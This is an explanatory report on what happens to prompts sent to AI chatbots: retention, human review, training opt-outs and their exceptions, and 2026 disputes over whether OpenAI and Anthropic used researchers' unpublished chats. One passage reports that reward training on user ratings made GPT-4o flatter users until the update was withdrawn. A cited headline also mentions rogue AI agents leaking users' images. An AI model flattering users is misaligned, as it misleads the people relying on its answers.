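# Confidential data in AI products: what a provider can promise and how anyone can check

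## What happens to a prompt, and who could see it?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres because most phones and laptops lack the memory and processing power for the largest models. Users send text over the internet to the company that runs the model (the provider), and its computers send back a response. Customer content means the prompts, uploaded files and responses, but not billing or usage records. Much of this content is private. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the terms and interfaces of five consumer chatbots and noted that people use them to discuss health symptoms, legal strategies and money worries, although providers have no duty of secrecy comparable to a doctor's or lawyer's.

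Providers respond to this by offering settings, contracts, audits and special hardware as assurances. The value of each depends on where the text goes and who can access it on the way.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's discharge letter into a chatbot and asks for a version the patient can understand. The letter starts out on the doctor's device, in an app or a browser tab, and a copy may stay there. Fortune (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT's desktop program saves conversations on the user's computer by default, with cloud storage as an option. The model runs elsewhere, so the text leaves the computer wherever the conversation is saved. Other software on the device may also be able to read the letter. Access Now, a digital-rights group, describes a set of browser extensions with some eight million users that collected people's chatbot prompts and the responses.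 Many promised "AI protection" for sensitive data. The extensions' maker shared what it collected with data brokers.

When the doctor presses enter, the device encrypts the letter and sends it over a connection secured by TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". Anyone tapping the network gets scrambled bytes. That protection ends at the provider's front end, the outermost servers that accept requests and pass them on to other machines. These servers hold the key and turn the letter back into plain text. They may belong to a contractor. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes a cloud AI service that Apple built to avoid such exposures, gives the example of a server that decrypts traffic and could log thousands of requests while an engineer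 is troubleshooting something else.

Safety classifiers, which are smaller models, then score the text for signs of dangerous or forbidden use. They too need the plain text. A high score can delay a request or block the response. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* lists extra checks of this kind for biology and cybersecurity questions.

The letter then reaches the processor that runs the main model. Software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and converts them to numbers, from which the model computes its response one token at a time. On an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the machine could copy all of this from memory. Apple points out that administrators can generally get that kind of control during an outage, which is why criminals try to steal their credentials. The service may also cache the model's intermediate results so that a second request beginning with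 the same letter takes less computation. OpenAI may keep this cache, encrypted, on the machine for up to 24 hours.

Several copies of a prompt can outlast the response. One is in the saved conversation, which is a kind of application state, meaning content the service stores so that a feature works. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of early December 2026, ordinary chats stay until the user deletes them, and a file saved to the user's library remains even if the chat it came from is deleted. Another copy may be in a log for abuse monitoring, the automated or human checking of content for forbidden use. For its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Consumer chats that classifiers flag as violations can be kept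 much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for the text and seven years for the classifier scores.

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside contractors read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs each access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed. All five providers that Christakis studied in February 2026 reserved the right to human review, but only Google's Gemini showed a warning about it on the screen where people type.

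The provider may also select the chat to train future models. According to Christakis, every major provider did this by default with consumer chats. The settings that turn it off have limits.

Deleting the chat removes it from the doctor's screen at once, but OpenAI and Anthropic may each take up to 30 days to erase it from their systems. OpenAI may keep text longer if it has already de-identified it (stripped it of names and other links to a person) and separated it from the account, or if it must keep it for security or legal reasons. In business workspaces, OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted file for up to another 30 days. Deletion also does not undo any training already done on the letter. Anthropic states that deleted chats remain part of models it has trained and of training runs under way.

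### Why encryption does not hide the text from the provider

Providers commonly advertise encryption "in transit" and "at rest". Encryption in transit is the TLS connection. Encryption at rest means that the provider scrambles the copies on its disks, so someone who steals a disk can't read them. Both are worth having, but the provider usually holds the keys, because its software has to decrypt the text to use it.

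Messaging apps such as Signal go further by using end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys only on the devices of the people talking. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2025), explains that this worked so well for messages and backups because no server needed to process them. A chatbot's server has to compute on the words, so the provider is in effect one of the two ends of the conversation. Providers can therefore read chats even when they promise not to train on them, according to *Confer*, from the news site Heise.

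OpenAI has indicated much the same through its plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about encrypting temporary chats but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). OpenAI later said its long-term roadmap included encryption on the user's own device to make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI, which implies that it could still access ordinary chats.

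There are ways to avoid this problem, but they are exceptions that a provider has to build on purpose. In nyudetail's *AI Assistants*, researchers at New York University describe methods that let a server compute on data while it stays encrypted. Apple's service relies on locked-down hardware.

### Two kinds of secret

The discharge letter is confidential data, meaning material that law, contract or professional duty requires someone to keep secret. The doctor owes the patient secrecy whether or not a chatbot is involved, and the rules on health records give a hospital something specific to ask a provider for. OpenAI, for instance, has a standard healthcare addendum that customers can sign before they send patient data through its API.

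A mathematician might paste in the draft of an unpublished proof. Nobody has a formal duty to keep it secret, and the mathematician may intend to publish it next month, but until then its value depends on others not having it. This is semi-confidential data, and business plans and unannounced products can be too. It is harder to protect than data under a formal duty of secrecy. Trade-secret law covers some business plans, but no statute specifically covers a half-finished proof, so the mathematician has no standard addendum to request and no regulator to complain to.

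De-identification also protects the mathematician's proof much less than it protects the patient's letter. Removing the patient's name and other identifying details, if done well, removes most of the potential harm, but a proof without the mathematician's name still contains the whole secret. A rival may not even need to see the proof, because learning that a certain method works on a certain problem could be enough for a strong team or model to find the rest. The result would then look like an independent discovery.

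A dispute in September 2026 concerned material of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been putting all their drafts on the equations of fluid flow into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, when they learned that OpenAI had its own proof in the same area. Buckmaster accused nobody. According to Wu's *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise*, OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that the company "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models.

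### Five things users fear

Someone who hesitates to paste a secret into a prompt may have any of five worries, and an assurance that settles one may not settle the others.

The most familiar risk is that a model will be trained on the prompt. In some cases, a person using that model could later recover parts of the text, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* (last reviewed August 2026). Even without recovering the proof word for word, a rival could benefit if training on it made the next model better at that problem.

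Staff may read a prompt even if it isn't used for training. In August 2025, contractors working on Meta's chatbot said they had read intimate conversations along with data identifying the users (OECD, *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors*, 2025). Fortune (2025) called human review common practice in the industry.

Outsiders may steal a prompt. In January 2025, security researchers found a database belonging to the Chinese provider DeepSeek that was open to anyone on the internet and contained users' chat histories and secret keys, as EDRi's *Artificial Insecurity* recounts. A provider's suppliers can also expose user data, as when an attacker accessed names and email addresses of OpenAI users through an analytics company.

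A court may obtain a prompt. In 2025, during the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve users' deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI confirmed this to VentureBeat after users found out. Its terms had always made an exception for legal obligations, so it had not broken a promise to those users.

Finally, a provider could analyze many users' chats together to learn which problems experts are working on and which approaches are promising, even if it never looks at any single conversation. Providers' terms tend not to rule this out. Anthropic's, for example, allow it to de-identify consumer data for research or statistics and then keep it beyond the usual periods. There is no public evidence that any provider has mined chats for unpublished ideas, but users would be unlikely to notice if one had.

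The most important risks for the discharge letter are reading, theft and seizure, because each shows a named patient's condition to a stranger. Training and inference across many chats are greater risks for the mathematician, and either could cause harm even if no person opens the draft.

### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion about AI privacy comes from hearing one of the following claims and taking it for another.

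| Claim | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on | The provider does not use the text to train models. | The provider may store the text, let staff read it, lose it to thieves or hand it to a court. |
| Not stored | The provider keeps no copy once it has processed the request. | The text still passes through the provider's memory, and the terms usually list exceptions. |
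| Not readable by staff | No employee or contractor can open the text. | Software may still store it, scan it or train on it. |
| Never received | The text does not reach the provider at all. | The user's own device may leak it. |

Temporary or "incognito" chats show how easily people take the first row to imply the second. These chats stay out of the visible history and out of training, but according to EFF, in August 2026 Gemini kept them for 72 hours and ChatGPT and Claude kept them for 30 days. Zero data retention, a set of terms available to some business customers, is a real "not stored" claim, though with exceptions. The weak form of "not readable by staff" is a rule about who may open a file, which depends on people following it. The strong form is encryption under a key that the provider does not hold, which would prevent staff from reading the file.

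Buckmaster asked about two of these claims: whether OpenAI's model had trained on his sessions and whether it had access to them. According to his account, as quoted by Wu, the reply was that the model did not look up user data, which addressed only access. He asked again about training and got no answer.

### Grounds for believing a claim

Any of the four claims may be true. A user's reasons for believing it can be much better or worse, and they run roughly in this order, from weakest to strongest:

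1. A stated policy is the provider's published account of what it does. The provider can revise it, and outsiders generally cannot test it: Apple observes that when a cloud AI service says it does not log certain data, researchers usually have no way to verify that.
2. A contract binds the provider to a particular customer, who can sue over a breach. The customer still has to find out that a breach took place.
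3. In an outside audit, an independent examiner inspects the provider's systems or records, within an agreed scope and period. The customer relies on the examiner's competence and on nothing having changed since.
4. With a technical check, the user's own device tests the service before it sends any text. The main method today is remote attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of the software it is running.
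5. Not sending the data leaves nothing on the provider's side to check.

Christakis distinguishes privacy that rests on promises from privacy that rests on constraints. Everything on this list up to and including the audit rests on promises. A contract is a much better promise than a web page, but as Wu argues, it gives the customer a remedy after a breach and no way to check how the data is handled. That may be enough for a hospital, which has lawyers and would suffer an injury the law recognises. It helps the mathematician less, because suing cannot restore priority for a result.

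The order reflects how little the user has to take on trust, which doesn't always match how safe the data is. A well-run data centre may protect a file better than a researcher's unencrypted laptop does. People can also send data without realising it. Wu notes that an assistant that runs its model on the user's machine still passes some of the text to someone else if it calls a web search or a remote tool.

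## What does switching off training change?

A training opt-out is a setting or default under which the provider says it will not use customer content to train models. People with consumer accounts rarely have any other assurance, because they have no negotiated contract and no technical way to check the servers. Switching training off stops that use of the content but leaves the other risks in place. The promise has exceptions, which differ between providers.

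### The switches in late 2026

The table below is based on the providers' own help pages. The ChatGPT column uses OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of 4 November 2026, and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August. The Claude column uses Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, as of August, and the storage periods Anthropic gave in July. The Gemini column uses Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of 26 October.

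| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and place of the switch | "Improve the model for everyone", in Settings under Data controls | "Help Improve our AI models", in Settings under Privacy | "Keep activity", in Gemini Apps activity |
| Default | On | The user chooses at sign-up | On for adults |
| Earlier chats, once the switch is off | OpenAI promises to leave out new conversations only | Anthropic leaves stored chats out of future training runs | Google promises to leave out future chats only |
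| Storage with the switch on | Until the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the chat, plus up to five years for a de-identified training copy | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| Storage with the switch off | Until the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the chat | 72 hours |

The third row matters a lot to someone who finds the switch late. A mathematician who has pasted drafts into Claude for six months can still switch off training and keep those drafts out of training runs that have not started. OpenAI's help page contains no such promise about older conversations.

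Turning off Google's Keep activity setting also shortens storage, but Gemini then saves no history and cannot connect to Google Workspace, the company's email and document apps. Someone who wants a lasting record of their work in Gemini therefore has to leave training on. ChatGPT and Claude users keep their history whether training is on or off.

Other services have similar controls. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared five assistants in September and found that Perplexity, an AI search service, turns on a switch called "AI Data Retention" by default. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has one called "Improve the Model", but Vonk found no statement of its default setting. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists Grok and Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that use conversations for training by default. It also notes that Meta's rules vary by country and that users in the EU have a right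 to object. Vonk found that paid personal plans, such as ChatGPT Plus and Perplexity Pro, have the same setting as free ones. For business accounts, OpenAI leaves content out of training by default.

### What gets through with the switch off

The feedback button is the easiest exception to trigger. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. A mathematician who clicks thumbs down because of an algebra slip may let OpenAI train on the whole draft. Anthropic has a similar rule. As of June 2026, it stores the full conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's identity and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, including uploads and data from connected apps, so one click can send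 Google unrelated chats.

Anthropic and OpenAI also make exceptions for safety. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use it to train models that detect harmful content, even with the switch off. OpenAI's opt-out is weaker for people in its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI may use content from what it calls Daybreak sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, whatever the switch says. It says the purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

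Some features and content have their own training controls, including ChatGPT's voice mode. In Codex, the main switch covers tasks, but the separate "Include environments" setting controls whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the workspace where Codex runs. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting. In Gemini, Google does not train on audio recordings or live video by default, but transcripts of the same sessions follow the Keep activity setting. Anthropic excludes from training the raw content that Claude fetches from a connected service such as Google Drive, but not text that someone copies from there into the chat.

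Human review also continues after a user switches off training, but for fewer purposes. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats to improve its services. Turning off Keep activity stops this for future chats, but it doesn't stop review for safety. Opting out at OpenAI likewise ends only the review done to improve its models.

Temporary chats are not used for training, whether the training setting is on or off. In ChatGPT, however, a temporary chat that the user saves becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting.

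### How the defaults have moved

Unlike its competitors, Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in, apart from exceptions such as feedback and safety flags. On 28 August 2025 it announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a deadline of 8 October, after which anyone who had not chosen could not use Claude until they did. (MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the original deadline as 28 September.) The change also covered Claude Code, the company's programming tool, on those accounts, but not business customers or the API.

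Anthropic extended storage to five years for users who agreed to training and kept its existing 30-day period for those who declined. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic also shortened its storage of feedback from ten years to five.

Whether this counts as training by default depends partly on how the term is defined. Anthropic presents it as a choice, and everyone did have to make one. But MacRumors described a pop-up in which users had to uncheck a box to refuse, so anyone who clicked through without reading would have agreed. For new accounts, Vonk noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's pricing page promised no training by default, but found no published statement of whether the sign-up switch starts on or off.

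*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is the fullest comparison of these policies. It covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including the policies in force in May 2025 and a later change by Anthropic. The researchers coded each document by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

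The researchers also found the documents hard to use. They had to read six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats, and nearly every company described some practices only on a secondary page. Amazon and Meta described no clear way to opt out. The paper is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in a table but stating in the text that there was no clear one. Only Microsoft said it removed specific kinds of personal information from chats before training on them. The study covers what the companies wrote, which may overstate or understate what they did.

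The defaults have barely changed since. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in late September 2026 that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations unless the user objected. Google's notice now explains its opt-out plainly. Other companies have begun to describe how they filter chats. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, as of August 2026, describes unlinking chats from the user's identity and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. OpenAI (2025) has described Privacy Filter, a tool that masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. Such filters help the patient more than the mathematician, because masking personal details doesn't hide the argument the mathematician wants to keep secret.

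King and colleagues stress that defaults matter because few people change them. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone" because they think it makes refusing feel selfish. Vonk uses these assistants every day but did not know the switch existed before researching the article.

### What "improve the model" can mean

After the dispute over the fluid-flow proofs, the programmer Simon Willison asked in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) what companies mean when they say they use data to improve model performance. For example, he asked whether a password-like key that slipped into one user's Codex session could come out in another user's, and whether a competitor could ask ChatGPT what a company is planning and get an answer based on that company's own brainstorming. Someone at OpenAI had once assured him that the company worked hard to prevent keys from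 leaking this way, but would not describe how.

The answer depends on which of several uses of chats a company has in mind. One is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. A chat in that collection is one document among a great many, but the model may learn facts and methods from it and can sometimes reproduce passages.

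A chat can also become an example for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. A person has probably read any prompt used this way. Google's reviewers, for instance, suggest better responses to users' prompts, and the company uses these suggestions to improve later responses.

A company can also train a model with reward signals. The model produces a response, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce responses that score well. The score can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, blames such training for the flattery that forced OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model. The score can also come from software that checks answers. With such software, a company could take only the question from a mathematician's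 chat and let a model practise on it thousands of times. None of the mathematician's draft would enter the training data, but the model could get better at the problem the mathematician hoped to be the first to solve.

Instead of training on a chat, a company may put it in an evaluation set, a collection of test questions for comparing models. This doesn't change any model directly, but it influences which version the company releases, and staff may study the questions that models fail. Product analytics, which counts and summarises what people use the service for, can show what experts are working on even if no model learns from their chats.

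OpenAI says that when business customers opt in to sharing their API data, it uses the data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality, and inform both evaluation and training. This doesn't show what happens to consumer chats, but it does show that a phrase like "improve our models" can cover more than training.

The consumer switches mostly refer to training. OpenAI's switch controls whether it may use content "to train our models", which on an ordinary reading covers pretraining, fine-tuning and rewards, apart from the feedback exception. The wording does not mention evaluation sets or analytics. Anthropic similarly promises on its help page to keep chats out of "future model training", and its storage page says it may de-identify personal data for research or statistics.

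Google is the most open about the gap. Its notice says that Google may anonymise people's chats and use the result to improve its services, whatever their settings in Gemini. Elsewhere, the notice says that improving services can include improving AI models. Google also promises not to use future chats to improve its AI models when Keep activity is off, unless the user sends feedback. These statements don't make clear whether anonymised material from an opted-out chat could still be used to improve its AI models.

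OpenAI's statement about the fluid-flow proofs is ambiguous in the same way. The phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" could describe rewritten chats in a training set or a table of popular topics.

### Why deleting a chat does not change a trained model

During training, software feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. The software adjusts the same weights for every other text in the collection. By the end, no particular weight holds the mathematician's draft, and the model runs without the file, so erasing the file doesn't change the weights.

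To remove the draft's influence exactly, the provider would have to go back to a copy of the model from before it was trained on the draft and repeat the training without it. For a large model, that could take months and cost a great deal of money. Providers instead promise to leave the text out of future training runs. Suppose the mathematician pastes the draft into Claude in March with training on, Anthropic starts a training run in April, and the mathematician deletes the chat in May. The draft stays in the April run, and the resulting model keeps its influence. Runs that begin in June should not include it.

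A model can repeat text from its training data even if, as Anthropic explains of its own models, it does not store text the way a database does. King and colleagues cite research in which models repeated personal data from their training sets, sometimes because an attacker had prompted them to. They also note that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible, so a provider could not easily tell a worried user how much a model had learned from a given chat.

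De-identification can make deletion harder still. When Google disconnects reviewed chats from a user's account to hide whose they were, it also removes the link that a deletion request would follow. Deleting the account's activity then no longer deletes those chats, and Google may keep them for up to three years. Anthropic says it tries to honour requests to delete personal data or stop processing it, but warns that these rights are limited and that applying them to a training dataset is complex.

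### What the user cannot see

When someone turns the switch off, the service records that choice. Software that later selects chats for a training dataset has to check that record and leave out the person's chats. Other programs then filter the selected text, copy it and mix it with other data. The user sees none of this. The switch shows "off" whether everything works, a bug makes the selection software skip the check, or the company has decided to ignore the setting. The user can't tell which from the chatbot's responses.

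The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes a September 2026 discussion on Hacker News in which some ChatGPT users said they had turned training off and later found it on again, in one case after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports. They could reflect a bug, a change of account or faulty memories, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which. These users could see that the switch had changed, but if a fault had let their chats into training while the switch still showed "off", they would have seen nothing wrong.

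The same week, a developer complained that OpenAI had two opt-outs, one in the app and one in its privacy portal, and asked whether using only one was enough. OpenAI answered that it was, which matches its documentation. The company's promise is therefore clear, but users still have to trust that the software works as promised.

Companies have good reasons to keep public promises. Regulators can punish deception, and Facebook had to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy, according to Fortune. Investigators can also ask for records that users never see. In May 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) and three provincial regulators published findings from a joint investigation of OpenAI's handling of personal information. A provider caught lying to consumers could also lose business customers, who pay more and have lawyers. If a provider ignored the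 training switch, many employees would have to know, and any of them could talk. These risks are a serious argument against the idea that a large provider simply ignores the switch.

But the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. If the chance is one in a thousand, a $5 billion fine has an expected cost of only $5 million. A vague promise weakens the deterrent further, because a company that puts opted-out questions in an evaluation set may not have broken any promise about training. The deterrent is also weak for semi-confidential data, since a mathematician who loses priority would struggle to trace the loss to a training run or to show an injury that a court recognises. The threat of a fine can make a company test its software more carefully, but the company still can't fix a bug that nobody has noticed.

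## Could researchers find out whether their chats had been used?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced scientific results similar to work that outside researchers had been discussing with the companies' AI tools. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Andreas Thom, asked OpenAI whether their sessions had contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist, raised the same worry about Anthropic. None of the three claimed to have proof. Both companies denied that this had happened, and outsiders have little evidence beyond the wording of those denials.

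### Three answers to Buckmaster

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year studying whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. They started from published papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blow-ups driven by an outside force. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a forced blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, and proving that they can blow up would settle a Millennium Prize problem worth $1 million.

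According to OpenAI's announcement, it began work on 1 September after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, and a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a forced Navier–Stokes blow-up on 5 September. Quanta Magazine reported that both sides published on 8 September, OpenAI 12 hours after Buckmaster.

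When Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI staff on 6 September, he asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He explained that the sessions contained all their drafts "for the whole of this project" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). OpenAI gave three answers over four days.

On the call, Buckmaster was told only that the model did not look up user data, which did not address whether the data had been used in training. In its announcement two days later, the provider again denied any access to the pair's work. It said only that it "cannot rule out" a contribution from de-identified data used in training, though it thought this unlikely.

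The following evening, OpenAI gave the New York Times a much firmer statement. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months had affected the model, through training or otherwise. This covers both parts of Buckmaster's question, but it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or cover anything Buckmaster typed before early July, when the project was already many months old.

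Those two months include the most valuable material, the August breakthrough and every draft of the Euler proof. If the statement is true, OpenAI's model did not learn from the pair's finished argument. But the statement does not cover the earlier months, when Buckmaster and Alpöge were working through the literature and extending preliminary results. A model could have learned from those sessions that the forced route was promising, which is much less than a proof but might still save a lot of searching.

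"Cannot rule out" on Tuesday and "impossible" on Wednesday could both be true if the remaining doubt concerned older prompts or Alpöge's account, or if OpenAI checked its records in between. The quoted sentence includes no reason for the two-month limit. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had stopped collecting chats for this model's training data by early July, so nothing typed later could have been included.

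OpenAI later said its answer came from an investigation. According to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of Tom Howarth's 20 October article in Science, the company found that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the proof. This appears to extend the denial to Alpöge, but it still covers only recent activity.

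OpenAI staff also gave assurances about how they ran the project. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician who took part in the calls, told reporters that "we did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security machines without live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. These statements are about access, but if a model had already learned something from a chat during training, it would still have that knowledge when run on secure machines.

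### One line for Thom

Thom, who works at TU Dresden, studies groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of a finite list of objects can imitate every finite part of it as closely as desired. For about 27 years nobody knew whether a non-sofic group existed. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had constructed one. The result is included in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

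The construction built on methods that Thom had published with Gábor Kun. Thom and a colleague in Dresden had also spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Thom wrote to Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* gives Sellke's full answer to that question: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

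Read literally, this denies both training and access, with no time limit. Thom reread it after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, in which the company addressed the two separately and was certain only about access. He concluded that the reply to him had probably also covered only access, and in posts on Mastodon, a social network, he called the reply "plainly dishonest". The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* presented his complaint as a second challenge to the company within days.

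His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the two disputes concern different models. OpenAI started training its Navier–Stokes model on 28 August, four weeks after it announced the non-sofic group. It may have known that Astra's training data contained no chats like Thom's but been less sure about the newer model's data. Sellke gave no basis for the denial, so Thom could not tell whether anyone had checked.

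Thom switched off training in ChatGPT on 29 June, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), about a month before OpenAI announced the result. OpenAI promises only that new conversations will not be used after the switch, so most of the chats he was asking about may have been eligible for training. If OpenAI did train on them, it would not necessarily have broken its terms, although Thom could still object that it had told him otherwise.

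Thom asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. Notebookcheck found no public response from the company as of 10 September.

### Mestre's enzymes

On 23 September Anthropic announced that roughly 950 Claude agents, working for about 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a pattern of repeated DNA. Mestre, at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

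According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. As worded, this is the broadest of the companies' denials, since it covers every user and has no time limit. It is also puzzling, because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 if the user agrees, and the company has confirmed that people review chats to improve its models, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*. The statement may refer only to the version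 of Claude that ran the enzyme search. It is also unclear whether "transcripts" includes summaries, or practice problems that software has made from a chat.

Anthropic denied having learned from Mestre's conversations, but he said he would stop using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### Other ways to reach the same result

A chat can explain one of these results only if the company was free to train on the chat, selected it, and used it before the model did the work. The chat must also have changed what the model could do. Other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true in the same case.

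Published work is an obvious alternative source for the ideas. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Kun and Thom's approach had been published too. Thom was suspicious because the model took his route, while most specialists favoured another, through quantum games. That is some evidence that the chats were used, but a model that can try many approaches quickly has less reason than a human to start with the most popular one. In Mestre's case, earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny.

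A rumour can also be enough to prompt a competitor to work on the same problem, and opting out of training doesn't protect against that. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company started because it had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. The rumour was wrong in its details, since the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. But it gave OpenAI reason to think that problems in the area might now be solvable, and OpenAI could afford to spend millions of dollars finding out. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original project has time to mature.

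Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. He took OpenAI's choice of a forced blow-up as a warning sign, because almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing one. But the official Millennium problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents. If so, it could have tried the forced route without a tip. A record of which groups it started, and when, could confirm OpenAI's account.

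Finally, two teams may make the same discovery independently. This has always happened in science, and it is likely to happen more often when many people use the same models. Scientific American described two papers on unclonable encryption, a topic in quantum cryptography, that nearly duplicated each other after separate researchers asked the same model the same question.

Chatbots are also so popular that somebody will almost inevitably have discussed a problem with one before the chatbot's maker solves it. Suppose that 40 specialists work on a problem and each has a one-in-four chance of having shared unpublished ideas with a given company's chatbot. The chance that none of them has is 0.75 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 100,000. The existence of such a chat is therefore almost no evidence that the company used it.

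A distinctive match, such as an unusual lemma, a private notation or a mistake that appeared only in the unpublished drafts, would be much stronger evidence that the chats had been used. Outsiders can look for these once both sides have published. In the Navier–Stokes case, Altman said the approaches appeared to be different, and for the Euler equations the two sides proved different theorems, one with an outside force and one without. However, Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. That similarity could have come from published papers that both sides could read.

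### Why removing names does not hide an idea

OpenAI's caveat about de-identified data is less reassuring than it may sound, because de-identification leaves a mathematician's argument intact. According to The CyberSec Guru, Thom said that removing a name "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea".

A person may still read what is left. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to Cornelißen's account of the same investigation, OpenAI employed hundreds of contractors for this. The contractors did not see usernames but sometimes read entire conversations. Most of them would not recognise the value of a half-finished proof, but an expert could, even with the username removed.

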